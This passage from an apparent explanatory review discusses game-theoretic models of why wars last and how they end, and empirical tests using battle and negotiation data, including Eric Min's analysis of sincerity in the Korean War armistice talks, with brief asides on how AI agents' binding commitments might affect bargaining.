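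The correction also makes some wars longer. In the 2003 equilibrium, A and a very strong B fight two battles before they settle, unless one of them wins the war first. In the corrected equilibrium with patient players and three types, they can fight three battles, because A learns nothing during B's turn to make an offer.

Slantchev maintains that the substantive conclusions of the original article all stand: fighting and bargaining both reveal information, replies to offers reveal more than battles do, and the war ends when the two sides' beliefs are close enough. He adds that this can happen before all private information has been revealed. This seems right, except that the evidence from bargaining now comes mainly from B's replies to A's offers. When both sides are patient, which is when the model predicts the longest wars, A learns nothing from B's own proposals. Yet B's freedom to make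 proposals was one of the main differences between this model and Powell's.

### When every type can afford to wait

The corrected proof also shows what A gains by delaying settlement for one battle to separate a moderately strong B from a very strong one. The gain equals how much more often A beats the moderately strong B than the very strong one, multiplied by how much more A would have to concede after losing the battle than after winning it. If both types are equally likely to win the next battle, the gain is zero, and A has no reason to screen.

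*Slow to Learn*, by William Spaniel and Peter Bils, describes a case in which types fail to separate because they all lose the same amount from delay. The example with rounds shows how this might happen. Suppose a weak B has supplies for only five rounds but fights as well as a strong B until they run out. If A would offer 60 in the next round after a refusal, waiting is worth 60 to a weak B and a strong B alike, so no offer below 60 would persuade a weak B to settle early. A can offer 60 now or keep fighting until B's supplies are low. The battles don't help A tell the types apart either, since both do equally well in them. A may therefore learn nothing for several rounds about which type it is fighting, even if it is quite sure that the two will do very differently in the long run.

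### Bargaining without turns

In all of these models, a side that refuses an offer has to wait a fixed time for the next one. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois 2012) allows both sides to make, change and accept offers at any moment, and offers then no longer rise. Each side holds to an extreme demand and fights on, hoping the other will give in, until much of the war has been fought. Both learn about each other as time passes, but they don't use what they learn to narrow their differences.

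The reason is how much a side loses by refusing. When the sides take turns, B accepts a modest offer today because it would otherwise have to fight until the next one arrives. When they can make and accept offers at any time, B can refuse now and accept a moment later while losing almost nothing, so it has no particular reason to accept now. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* stresses that this is different from making the turns very short, because a side that refuses would still have to wait for the next turn.

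Slantchev had already noted that a model can fairly easily produce delay in reaching a settlement if players may withhold offers. He required them to make offers so that any delay he found would be harder to dismiss. Langlois and Langlois remove that requirement, and their result looks more like wars in which leaders barely negotiate for years.

But their challenge is mainly to learning through offers. The fighting in their model follows the engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations, in which each army's losses depend on the size and effectiveness of the other. The model leaves out chance, which Langlois and Langlois say would be needed to include uncertainty about military capabilities. Their belligerents therefore can't learn from a surprising victory or defeat, as A does in Slantchev's model. The result suggests that two sides unsure of each other's resolve may stand firm for a long time,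 but we can't infer from it what they would do after a battle that showed one of them to be much weaker than expected.

### Who can make offers, and what happens while they wait

Many of these results depend on the rules of bargaining. If only the uninformed side, A, makes offers, a strong B gets no more than it could expect from fighting, and A keeps everything the settlement saves. A learns only from B's replies and from the battles, because B can't signal with proposals. If B can make proposals, it can claim part of the savings. It may also be able to signal with its proposals, but since the 2006 correction it is less clear when it would choose to.

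Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, show that allowing both sides to make offers may not be enough. They examine an earlier model by Powell that treats war as a costly lottery. The two sides alternate proposals, but each can go to war only after the other has made one. Suppose a state has 30 percent of a territory, could expect the equivalent of 50 percent from war, and has a discount factor of 0.9. When its turn comes, it proposes only 48 percent for itself, less than war is worth to it, because its rival knows it can't attack until the next period. The rival has all the bargaining power, so the state never gains by making a counteroffer. It either accepts the rival's first offer or goes to war.

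Leventoğlu and Tarar change the model so that either side can attack in any period. An equilibrium with a risk of war still exists. But if the dissatisfied state is at least moderately patient, there is also an equilibrium in which it answers a low offer with a counteroffer, which its rival accepts. They think the second equilibrium is more plausible when both exist, because war is costly and a state has no obvious reason to stop negotiating. In the Agadir Crisis of 1911, Germany first demanded the whole of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several exchanges of offers, it settled for considerably less without a war.

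Patience makes peace possible in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model but prolongs the war in Slantchev's, because the models differ in what happens between offers. In the first, a dissatisfied state that waits only has to live with the status quo a little longer. In the second, every refusal leads to a battle, and a patient state will endure battles for the sake of a better settlement. Fey and Ramsay (2007) observe in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that researchers typically don't know whether a result from one set of bargaining rules will hold under another. For a war already under way, one of the most important rules is whether the two sides can stop shooting while they talk.

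## Why fighting can last after much has been learned

In the example with rounds, a strong B fights for one round because A can't raise its offer until the round is over. Real governments can send a new offer the same day, so by this logic their wars should end almost as soon as they begin. But *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, a draft paper (Fearon and Jin 2021), reports that since 1945 the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months and the median civil war eight years. The explanations below all assume rational leaders, but they differ in whether the two sides still have anything to learn and in how much a binding promise would help.

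### Why frequent offers should bring quick agreement

Suppose a dealer doesn't know how much a customer would pay for a painting. The dealer would like to ask a high price first and lower it if the customer refuses. A keen customer may pay the high price if the lower one is a year away, but will wait if it is a minute away. The dealer can't credibly promise to hold the price, because once the customer refuses, a lower price is better than no sale. So a dealer who can change the price quickly has to start close to the lowest amount the customer might be willing to pay, and they trade almost at once. This is the Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, and economists have since proved versions of it.

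The same thing happens in a war if A is unsure only about what fighting costs B. In the earlier example of this kind, A first offers 34, which only a reluctant B accepts, and then 40. If A can make offers ten times as often, a reluctant B that refuses fights only a tenth as long before the next offer, so it won't accept less than about 39.4. If offers can come even more often, A has to offer nearly 40 at the start, and there is almost no war.

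In Fearon and Jin's version, the prize yields 1 a year in peacetime. During the war, A gets 0.3 a year, a resolute B gets 0.5 and a reluctant B gets 0.1. A fight to the finish would last a year on average, and each side would be equally likely to win. The discount rate is 5 percent a year, and A initially puts the probability that B is reluctant at 0.75. The war lasts at most three months if A makes an offer every month, three weeks if A makes one every week, and three days if A makes one every day.

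AI agents that could exchange offers every second would therefore hardly fight at all over this kind of uncertainty, whether they acted for a state or for themselves. The only promise they would need to keep is the settlement. But they could still go to war if one of them could make binding threats. Suppose A could bind itself to offer 20 once and then fight to the finish if B refuses. A reluctant B would accept, and a resolute B would fight. If A thinks B is reluctant with probability 0.75, the threat is worth 70 to A on average, compared with about 60 from making frequent offers. A would therefore choose the quick settlement only if it couldn't make the threat.

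### When the secret is strength

Fearon and Jin compare uncertainty about strength to the market for used cars. The seller knows whether the car is sound, and a buyer who pays the price of a sound car for a bad one will regret it. In a war, A is the buyer, and it wants to buy peace. In the example with rounds, a strong B won't settle for less than 60. A expects 66 from fighting a weak B to the end, so it would rather fight a weak B than give it more than 34. If A offers between 34 and 60 and B accepts, A learns that B is weak and that the offer was too high.

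This can't happen when A is unsure only about B's costs, since A would then rather give either type 40 than fight it.

A can't avoid the problem by stopping at 34. If a weak B were sure to accept 34, a refusal would prove that B was strong, and A would offer 60 at once. A weak B would therefore refuse 34 too, so A has to keep raising its offer through the range it would regret. A weak B rarely accepts in that range, because if it were likely to accept, A would do better to hold its offers down. So A learns very little from a refusal and remains unwilling to jump to 60.

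The time this takes does not shrink to zero as offers become more frequent. A weak B will consider accepting 34 only if the offer of 60 is far enough away that waiting for it, with the risk of collapsing first, is also worth just 34. In the example, that means about 1.15 rounds of fighting. The general formula is

T = ln(1/s) / (ρ + λ).

Here λ is the rate at which a war against a weak B ends in the collapse of one side, and ρ is the discount rate. The fraction s is the width of the bargaining range with a weak B divided by the difference between what a strong B and a weak B expect from war. In the example, the range runs from about 26 to 34 and the difference in expectations is about 34, so s is a quarter.

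Suppose A can make offers at any moment. In the example, A offers 60 immediately if it initially puts the chance that B is weak below about 0.19. Above that threshold, the longest possible war lasts 2T if A learns nothing about B from battles, and at most T if it does learn from them. Informative battles shorten the war because each round that B survives is evidence of its strength, and because a weak B is less likely to survive long enough to profit from a bluff.

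The chance of a settlement is therefore U-shaped over time. At first A's offers are below 34, so A gains if a weak B accepts, which often happens. Then B almost never accepts for a long period. Finally A offers what a strong B wants, and the war ends. In one of Fearon and Jin's examples, a strong B would win 30 percent of fights to the finish and a weak B none, and A learns nothing from battles. A weak B accepts the first monthly offer with a probability of about 0.9 and the second with about 0.8, and after that it almost always refuses. A takes about four and a half years to make the final offer. But a fight to the finish lasts only a year on average in this example, so the chance that neither side collapses before then is about 1 percent.

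Even a small difference in strength between the types can make a war much longer. In the version above with monthly offers, the war lasts at most three months. If the resolute type would also win 51 percent of fights to the finish and the reluctant type 49 percent, the maximum rises to nine months. With daily offers, it is still six and a half months.

Some of the longest wars in the model are insurgencies. In one example, the rebels can't overthrow the government, which would take three years on average to crush a weak rebel group and could never crush a strong one. If fighting destroys a tenth of what the prize yields, the war lasts 3.4 years on average and up to 8.7 years. Making offers weekly instead of monthly reduces the maximum only to 8.5 years. Fearon and Jin say that the model is too simple for calibration to mean much, but these figures show that private information can keep a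 war going for years.

According to Wikisum's *Powell*, another set of student notes, Powell thought in 2006 that private information could explain why wars start but was not very good at explaining why they last. Baliga and Sjöström defend the informational explanation with a result that holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. They assume that settlements bind both sides.

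By Baliga and Sjöström's argument, A at even odds in the example with rounds would rather fight to the end than offer 60, because a weak B would take the 60 too. The same is true whenever A puts the chance that B is weak above about 0.44, so A won't offer 60 until fighting has lowered its estimate to that level. They also describe an equilibrium in which A offers nothing at all until then. If A started at 0.9, this would take nearly three rounds.

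In all these cases, A doesn't know how strong B is. If A could observe B's strength directly, the two sides would settle at once. Helping B to fight is a less reliable way to end the war. Baliga and Sjöström find that weapons only a strong B can use prolong the conflict, because A then has to concede more to satisfy a strong B. Outside support brings a quick settlement only if it makes even a weak B hard to defeat.

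Binding promises help less here because the settlements in these models are already binding, so Fearon and Jin also ask what a mediator could achieve if both sides could bind themselves to a complete plan, including how long to fight. In the example with even odds, under the least wasteful plan, a weak B gets about 53 immediately, while a strong B fights for about a fifth of a round and then gets 60. Some fighting has to remain because otherwise a weak B would claim to be strong.

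For this plan to work, A must give 53 to an opponent it now knows is weak, even though A would rather fight. Fearon and Jin consider such promises unrealistic for states and rebel groups. AI agents might be able to make them, but A would have little reason to agree. The plan gives A only the 43 it expects from a fight to the finish, whereas A gets about 49 by making its own offers in the example with rounds.

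### When accepting an offer reveals weakness

An earlier draft of *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) describes a government that makes offers to a rebel group. Settlements do not bind, because the government can change the terms after the rebels accept. Fearon wanted to explain why belligerents often fight for months or years without making any offer the other side might accept.

In the running example, if a weak B accepts an offer that a strong B would refuse, A learns that B is weak. A can then cut its offer to 26, since a weak B would get no more by going back to war. Accepting therefore gives a weak B a good deal only briefly. If it refuses, it gets the 26 that fighting is worth to it, plus some chance of surviving until A offers 60. Fearon calls this the ratchet effect, a term from economics.

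If A paid more at the start to make up for the later cut, a payment large enough to persuade a weak B would also attract a strong B, which could take the money and go back to war. If A can change the terms very quickly, there is no offer that a weak B would accept and a strong B would refuse. A can still learn by fighting, because a weak B is more likely to collapse. So A makes demands that both types refuse, and if B survives long enough, A offers 60. Both types accept this offer, so A learns nothing from the acceptance that would tempt it to change the terms, and the settlement lasts even though nothing enforces it.

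If A were unsure only about B's costs, which fighting can't reveal, it would do best to offer 40 immediately, and the ratchet effect would cause no delay. The long war happens only if A is unsure about B's strength and can't commit to its future offers.

Fearon wrote in 2007 that if settlements were binding, the delay would disappear as offers became more frequent. Fearon and Jin's later draft shows that this is wrong when the secret is about strength. The table applies their formulas to the example with rounds, assuming that A can make offers at any moment. The second row uses a formula they conjecture but have not proved.

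| Longest possible war, in rounds | A thinks B is weak with probability 0.5 | A thinks B is weak with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can bind themselves to a complete plan | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Only settlements bind | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Nothing binds | 1.7 | 4.3 |

In the last row, the war lasts until battles alone have sufficiently lowered A's estimate that B is weak. It would be shorter if battles distinguished strong opponents from weak ones more quickly. But partial information can also make it longer. If A hears something that raises that estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, the longest possible war grows from 1.7 rounds to 4.3. If A became certain that B was weak, they would settle at once on 26, but while a small doubt remains, a weak B still has a reason to hold out.

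These figures assume that A has all the bargaining power once it knows that B is weak. Fearon and Jin also consider the opposite case, in which a weak B can insist on 34, the most A would give to avoid fighting. In this case, if A is confident enough that B is weak, it begins with serious offers, which a weak B may accept. Once the offers reach 34, A can't credibly promise more to a weak B, so serious bargaining stops until A is ready to offer 60.

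In this model, A's terms can stay the same for most of the war and then change suddenly. Fearon and Jin think this pattern fits real wars better than mutual optimism does, because sides that were learning from every battle should keep adjusting their demands. They cite the political scientist Dan Reiter's study of six major interstate wars, in which leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. Reiter says one reason was that they feared a concession would look weak.

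An AI agent that could bind itself to leave agreed terms unchanged would avoid the ratchet effect but still face the used-car problem. This would move it from the last row of the table to the second. The gain is small if A initially gives even odds that B is weak, but large if A is fairly sure of it. The other side would have to be able to verify that the promise was binding. If the agent acts for a state, the promise must bind the state as well, since a government that can replace its negotiating system can also change the terms.

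### When there is nothing left to learn

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) doubt that opponents in almost constant contact could need many years to learn about each other. They turn to the commitment problem, particularly large, rapid shifts of power. A state that expects to become weaker may attack now because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. Powell argued in 2006 that first-strike advantages are a case of the same problem, because a side that doesn't strike gives the advantage to its opponent.

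Shifting power can cause long wars because the declining side has to keep fighting until its rival is no longer a threat. Fearon gives the example of the Allies in the Second World War, who demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe any agreement with Hitler would hold. More information about the balance of forces would not have changed their minds about that.

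But Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, of which 67 ended short of total victory. If distrust caused those 67 wars, something must have reduced it before the two sides settled. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that fighting destroys resources until a surprise attack is no longer worth making.

In the model, both sides know everything about each other. In each period, they can divide all their resources, including the prize, and then each decides whether to attack. Both sides lose resources in a battle, and one may collapse, in which case the other takes everything left. If only one side attacks, only the other can collapse.

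In an example from Leventoğlu and Slantchev's 2006 draft, two sides fight over a prize worth 12, and each has another 30 of its own, for a total of 72. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle has an 18 percent chance of causing a collapse. They fight twelve battles and, if both survive, make peace in period 13 with 48 left between them.

They can't settle one period earlier. If they split the remaining 50 equally, a side that keeps the peace has 25. A side that launches a surprise attack instead has an 18 percent chance of taking the 48 that would be left, and otherwise the two sides settle in the next period with 24 each. The attack is worth about 28 on average, so neither side can trust the other to keep the peace.

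If the two sides settle in period 13, each will have 24. A surprise attack in that period offers an 18 percent chance of 46, but if it fails, the next chance to settle doesn't come until period 20. The fighting in between makes the attack worth slightly less than 24, so peace holds. Later chances to settle come in periods 24, 27 and 29, closer and closer together as the two sides run out of resources. Peace depends on the threat of a long war after a betrayal, and that threat isn't credible when both sides know they could soon make peace again.

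If they split the 48 equally, each ends the war with 24. Either could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the beginning. They fight anyway because, at each stage, earlier losses can't be recovered and only the next few battles matter to the decision.

The example is a weaker account of how most wars end. The chance that neither side collapses in twelve battles is only about 9 percent, so more than nine in ten of these wars would end in total victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev chose the numbers as an illustration, and a lower risk of collapse in each battle would make settlements more common if the war lasted equally long. But that risk can't be lowered freely, because they prove that peace becomes impossible only when the risk of collapse and the resources at stake are large enough.

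Both sides have full information in this model, so learning more would not shorten the war. If they could bind themselves not to attack, they could divide the 72 in the first period and never fight. If they could only bind themselves to fight to the end after any betrayal, they could make peace from period 6 onwards. In the first five periods, there is so much to win that even this threat would not deter a surprise attack.

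AI agents that could make such promises verifiable would therefore gain most where distrust is the only obstacle to a settlement. If the distrust comes from an expected change in power, the promise has to hold after that change. An agent that expects to become much stronger would have to bind its future self and any copies or successors that might act on its goals.

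## Do real wars end when battles have settled expectations?

The models make different predictions about when peace comes. If two sides learn from battles until their estimates agree, each battle should tend to bring peace nearer. If some governments bluffed their way into wars they did not want, they should give up early, and the wars that remain should be harder to end. In Fearon and Jin's model, the chance of a settlement starts high, falls almost to nothing for a long time, and then jumps. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, peace comes when the fighting has destroyed enough, even though neither side has learned anything.

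Comparing these patterns with real wars requires knowing what happened inside each war. Ramsay (2008) pointed out in *Settling It on the Field* that earlier tests, including Slantchev's from 2004, had compared whole wars or single years of war. Such data hide the order of events. A year in which one side wins four battles and then loses four looks the same as a year in which the front never moved, but a government living through it would probably have changed its mind at least twice.

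### Does a battle predict the end of a war?

Ramsay, who also co-wrote the theorem on mutual optimism, therefore compared 379 battles from a US Army dataset on twentieth-century wars. He split wars with several participants into pairs of opponents, which gave him 35 pairs. For each battle, he checked whether the war between that pair ended after it. That happened 35 times, or after about 9 percent of the battles.

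The battles in the data last from less than an hour to 130 days, so counting battles would poorly measure how much the two sides had seen of each other. Ramsay instead used the number of days they had spent in battle so far. He estimated how the chance of peace changes with that number without assuming a straight-line relationship, because the two accounts of learning he wanted to compare predict different shapes. If the sides learn from battles who would win a long war, the chance of peace should keep rising. If battles mainly expose governments that were bluffing about their resolve, it should rise and then fall, because the bluffers soon quit and the remaining wars are between governments that would have fought even with full knowledge.

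Ramsay found a statistically significant and strongly nonlinear relationship between days of battle and the end of wars, so an extra day of fighting does not add the same amount to the chance of peace throughout a war. This is weak evidence of learning, because each day of battle also kills soldiers and uses up supplies, and the variable therefore measures exhaustion too. Even two governments that had known everything about each other from the start might be readier to stop after a hundred days than after ten.

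His result on the run of victories is closer to what we would expect if states learn from battles. Each additional net victory for the state that started the war lowers the chance that the war ends with a given battle by about one percentage point. Ramsay interprets this as the initiator testing its opponent, fighting on while victories confirm its hopes for a war to the finish and becoming willing to stop if it keeps losing. However, the effect is no longer close to significant when he removes days of battle from the analysis.

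Surprises should teach more than expected results do, so Ramsay also measured how surprising each battle was. For the first battle of a war, he estimated what the two states should have expected from their relative resources. For each later battle, he measured how far the result departed from the initiator's share of the rate of losses up to that point. Large surprises had no statistically significant effect on whether the war ended. Neither did a large gap between the two sides' rates of loss, which he used to measure coercion. The surprise result is some evidence against the learning account, but it depends on a formula for what leaders should have expected, and Ramsay had no record of what they did expect.

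Politics mattered more than any single victory. A battle was about 19 percentage points less likely to end a war if one of the belligerents was a liberal democracy, but this effect roughly disappeared if the democracy had started the war. Ramsay notes that this differs from Slantchev's 2004 results, in which the effect of regime type disappeared after controlling for factors such as the length of the fighting. Together, Ramsay's variables account for about a fifth of the variation in whether a battle was the last.

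The data have serious gaps. They cover mainly Western powers and Israel, and they leave out naval battles, so the Russo-Japanese War appears to end at Mukden in March 1905 instead of at Tsushima in May. They include more than twenty battles on the island of Okinawa but only one from the whole Winter War between Finland and the Soviet Union. Splitting wars into pairs of countries also creates some odd endings. The only battle in the data between Britain and Japan, in Malaya in 1941, counts as the end of a war. Ramsay recoded doubtful cases like this one and got the same results. But 16 of his 35 pairs come from the two world wars, and those are hard to treat as independent cases.

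### Two centuries of battles and talks

Ramsay found that negotiations before an armistice made no difference to whether a war ended, but he called his measure of diplomacy poor and hoped someone would collect better data. The political scientist Eric Min did so for *Words of War* (2025). He recorded 1,708 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states, from the Franco-Spanish War of 1823 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The belligerents were negotiating on 17 percent of the 36,834 days of war.

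Min gives a battle a score of +1 if the state that started the war won it, −1 if the other side did, and 0 if neither did. He adds up the scores for the previous 60 days and ignores the sign of the total. The result, which he calls recent imbalance, is high when one side has won many more battles than the other and zero when both have won equally often. Three victories and one defeat give a 2, and so do one victory and three defeats.

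Whether Min's measure captures information depends on which model is right. In the running example, an even record of victories and defeats leaves A's belief where it started, so a score of zero is correct. But in Smith and Stam's model, an even record can bring the two sides' estimates close together. Min's measure would then stay near zero throughout the war, even though the fighting had almost settled the disagreement.

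Min also considers a risk that the models in earlier sections leave out. A government that asks for talks may look weak and encourage its enemy to fight harder, so without outside pressure it will usually ask only after battles have clearly shown which side is ahead. Outside pressure lowers that risk because a government can accept someone else's invitation without seeming to beg. It may also accept with no intention of settling.

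The pattern of talks fits this. Talks that the belligerents sought themselves ended the war 34 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for talks that third parties pressed on them. In his statistical analysis, Min found that clear battlefield trends predict negotiations much better than stagnation does. This contradicts political scientist William Zartman's influential ripeness theory, which holds that the time for talks comes when both sides are suffering in a stalemate and can see a way out. Min finds a weaker link between one-sided fighting and talks that end the war when outside pressure is strong, as it has been since 1945.

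The two world wars account for about 47 percent of the battles. Vietnam has only fifty in a dozen years, because a list of battles captures guerrilla war badly. The list also gives a skirmish for a bridge the same weight as Verdun. For reasons like these, Alex Weisiger used casualties instead of battles in *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), one of the few earlier attempts to quantify the fighting within wars. Min objects that casualty figures are often worse. Historians' estimates for the battle of Manila in 1945, for example, run from 100,000 to 500,000. Casualties also partly reflect the losses a government was willing to accept for an objective, so they are a less convincing source of outside information than the objective's fall.

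Min also had to decide what counts as winning a battle. In September 1941 the Germans took Kiev and claimed to have killed over 600,000 Soviet soldiers, but the battle delayed their advance, which helped save Moscow. He scores Kiev as a German victory because that is what both governments could see at the time. This is the right choice for studying beliefs, but a government that understood how much the delay would hurt Germany would have learned something different from the same battle.

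### Scoring sincerity in Korea

Min's most detailed evidence comes from the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and a United Nations force led by the United States fought for the South. China entered in force that November. By June 1951 the front had settled near the thirty-eighth parallel, where the war had begun, and leaders on both sides had privately concluded that neither could win outright. Armistice talks opened in July 1951, but the fighting continued until July 1953.

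This is already hard to reconcile with the idea that wars end when expectations converge. Slantchev's Principle of Convergence does not require either side to expect defeat, so a shared expectation of stalemate should be enough to end a war. Yet China suffered about half of its casualties after the talks began. Min argues that the two sides started talking too early because of outside pressure and a Soviet diplomat's public suggestion, which gave them both political cover. They agreed that neither would conquer Korea, but they did not yet agree on how the rest of the war would go.

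To see how the fighting affected the talks, Min combined two sets of documents. The UN Command's staff filed 1,102 reports, covering almost every day of the war, in a standard vocabulary. Min counted terms for gaining ground, such as "advance" and "capture", and for losing it, such as "withdraw", and took casualty figures from the same reports. For each day of the talks, he calculated how one-sided the previous 60 days of fighting had been and how many casualties there had been, giving recent days more weight.

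The other documents were the transcripts of all 713 meetings, about 7,000 pages. Min divided long statements into 300-word segments, read 800 segments, half from each delegation, and marked each as sincere or insincere. A sincere segment discussed only concrete points on the agenda. An insincere one contained open hostility or obstinacy, such as accusations of lying or mass murder. A speaker could reject every proposal from the other side and still count as sincere. Min then trained a program on most of the marked segments and tested it on the rest. The program used only how often each word or common phrase appeared. When he applied it to the whole record, it classified 61 percent of 13,526 statements as sincere.

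The scores pass some reasonable checks. The historian Walter Hermes described the meetings of junior staff officers as the most serious, and the program classed about 60 percent of each delegation's statements in those meetings as sincere. In the formal plenary sessions, the figure was 48 percent for the UN Command and 36 percent for the Communists. Of the 24 most hostile days, 22 involved whether prisoners of war had to go home against their will, the issue that blocked an agreement longest.

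Sincerity fell and recovered during the first weeks of talks, drifted downwards from about March 1952, reached its lowest point just before the UN Command broke off the talks that October, and rose sharply in 1953. One might expect a steady rise instead if the sides had been learning their way towards a settlement. Progress on substance could also go backwards. In February 1952, after nearly three months of talks about which neutral countries would supervise the armistice, the Communists nominated the Soviet Union, though the Americans knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting for the other side. The share of statements about neutral nations that were insincere rose from 59 percent before the nomination to 81 percent afterwards.

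Both sides used the Korean armistice talks to stall. Chinese and Soviet sources released decades later indicate that China entered them to gain time to strengthen its positions. In November 1951 the UN Command offered to fix the armistice line where the armies then stood if the sides reached a full agreement within thirty days, and Communist forces used that time to reinforce and resupply. Stalin urged the Communist delegation to bargain hard because he thought a long war would weaken American resolve and strain American alliances. General Omar Bradley and the diplomat Charles Bohlen concluded in late 1951 that the UN Command was doing well and did not urgently need an agreement, but should keep talking, largely to satisfy America's allies. More recently, according to *Words of War*, Kyiv refused Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022 because it feared that Russia wanted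 time to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive, and Russian sources later confirmed that it did.

In most of the models, a refusal or a counteroffer is evidence about a side's strength or resolve. If each side may be negotiating in order to rearm, its offers reveal less, and its willingness to negotiate does not by itself show that expectations have converged.

Still, sincerity varied with the fighting. Min estimates that a statement by the UN Command in a plenary session had a 38 percent chance of being sincere when fighting over the previous 60 days had been as even, and losses as low, as at any point in the talks. The chance rose to 70 percent when the fighting had been as one-sided and losses as high as they ever were, and to about 55 percent when only one of the two changed. The two sides also responded to different losses. The UN Command became more sincere after losing ground,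 and the Communists after losing men as prisoners, the only Communist losses that the reports counted. Min connects this difference with what each side worried about. Mao had noted in November 1951 that the war was taking almost a third of China's budget, while the Americans had more to spend and cared most about where the line would run.

This is the best evidence so far that wartime bargaining follows the battlefield from week to week, but three things limit what it can show about learning. First, Min scored tone, so a hopeless demand in polite language would count as sincere. In Slantchev's model, a very strong B makes that kind of demand to prove its strength. Min accepts that such demands can be misscored, but argues that the other side's angry reaction usually reveals that they are insincere, as it did with the Soviet nomination.

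The topic of the talks also changed with the fighting. The front moved more in late 1951, when the delegates were arguing about where to draw the line, than in 1952, when they were deadlocked over prisoners. Min controls for the season, the level of the meeting, changes of leadership and the American election, but he doesn't describe a control for the agenda item. The topic may therefore explain some of the extra hostility in quiet periods. A dispute about prisoners is also hard to settle by learning who would win, since President Truman opposed forced return partly on moral grounds.

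The other limit is that heavy casualties may make a government negotiate more seriously simply because it wants them to stop. Min describes the Communists as worried about whether they could bear the losses, which sounds more like coercion than learning about the enemy. His estimates also show a significant change in the talks after Stalin's death in March 1953, from which neither army learned anything new about the other.

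### Stubborn opponents instead of strong ones

Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, uses Min's data to argue for a different kind of uncertainty. He estimates that in a quarter of wars one side had at least ten times the resources of the other, and he finds it hard to believe, for instance, that Argentina did not know in 1982 that Britain was stronger. In his model, both sides know each other's strength exactly, but neither knows whether the other is obstinate, meaning that it is fighting out of vengeance or ethnic hatred and will never accept less than everything. Obstinacy is improbable, but a side that wants a good deal can pretend to be obstinate by refusing to give way.

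Each side demands the whole prize until it gives in, and must decide how long to hold out. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent will soon concede makes up for what the side loses by waiting. The weaker side loses more by waiting, so it needs a higher chance of a concession to keep holding out. In equilibrium, the stronger side therefore concedes at a faster rate once the war is under way. The longer one side refuses to concede, the more convinced the other becomes that it is obstinate.

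The weaker side has a chance to avoid all this by conceding at the outset. In the version of the model where the sides pause the fighting while they negotiate, the probability that it doesn't is

q = μ^(1 − r).

Here μ is the initial probability that a side is obstinate, and r is what the stronger side would lose if talks broke down for good, as a fraction of what the weaker side would lose. If μ is 0.05, the weaker side holds out 7 percent of the time when r is 0.1, 22 percent when r is 0.5, and 74 percent when r is 0.9. Wars between very unequal opponents are rare in the model, but a weaker side that holds out can do well. As the chance of obstinacy and the model's other frictions shrink towards zero, a side that inflicts three times the costs it suffers gets its way in only a quarter of the wars that don't end at the start.

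In this model, battlefield news takes the form of rare events that destroy part of the prize. After such an event, one side may concede immediately. If neither does, both go back to waiting, but they concede at a faster rate because the cost of fighting is now larger compared with what is left to win. The loser already knew it was weak, and the battle changed only the stakes. A researcher who saw concessions follow a major battle might wrongly conclude that the loser had learned of its weakness from the fighting.

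Ramos-Mercado tests the model on 92 wars, adding yearly data on each state's population, industry and armed forces. Disputes that became wars were more evenly matched than those that did not, as the model predicts. Before 1914, wars lasted about 11 months on average, and 66 percent ended within a week of a peace negotiation. Later wars lasted several months longer, and the share that ended this way fell by 29 percent. He also finds that days when fighting pauses tend to precede more fighting, which fits the model's conclusion that ceasefires slow concessions. However, the estimates for days that combined a pause with negotiations are not statistically significant.

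Governments choose when to pause and when to talk, so these associations may not be causal. The draft's attempted correction uses changes in national resources, such as population and industrial capacity, that a government can't easily control. This works only if those changes affect the length of a war solely by affecting pauses and talks, but shrinking industry seems likely to affect a war in many other ways. The figures for very unequal wars are also unreliable, because the draft has their share falling after 1914 from 35 to 23 percent in one place and rising from 18 to 29 percent in another.

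Very unequal wars don't refute the informational account either. The index of national resources includes steel production and urban population, and Argentina could not learn from it how much of its strength Britain would send 8,000 miles to fight over some islands. A rebel group or a small state can also know that it is much weaker while its opponent remains unsure whether the weaker side can be crushed, as in Fearon and Jin's examples of insurgency. But the model does show that a long war and a sudden concession after a disaster are possible when neither side has any doubt about strength. Min's data can't rule this out, because they record battles and talks but not what the sides believed.

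### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

A battle changes the military position as well as beliefs. In the best-of-three war described earlier, B's first victory would have raised B's chance of winning the war from 0.78 to 0.91 even if A had known from the start that B was strong. A would still have had to offer more, so an improved offer after a defeat is not evidence that anyone learned anything.

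The timing of peace is better evidence than its terms, because two sides that knew each other's strength and could trust each other would have settled before the battle. But timing is ambiguous too, because fighting can also end a war by destroying what made a surprise attack tempting or by inflicting losses that one side can no longer bear. Days of battle and casualties increase in these cases just as they do when fighting reveals each side's strength.

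Commanders also tend to attack where they expect to win, so battles are not random trials. In Min's data, the attacker won about two thirds of the time. Opponents know that commanders choose this way, so a successful attack on a weak point should change few minds compared with a failed attack. Scoring every victory as 1 ignores this difference.

Direct evidence of what each side believed is mostly missing. Min calls prior expectations "essentially unobservable", which is why he scores battles by who held the ground. Archives sometimes help. Private American, Chinese and North Korean papers from 1951, for example, show that leaders had given up on total victory. But such papers survive unevenly, and they record only what officials were willing to write to each other. It is also unclear whose beliefs matter. *How Do Wars End*, an essay published by the French military research institute IRSEM,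 returns to Clausewitz's division of war among the people, the army and the government, and notes that each may be ready for peace at a different time and for different reasons. If a government has learned that it can't win but its public has not, the war may continue after the expectations recorded in the archives have converged.

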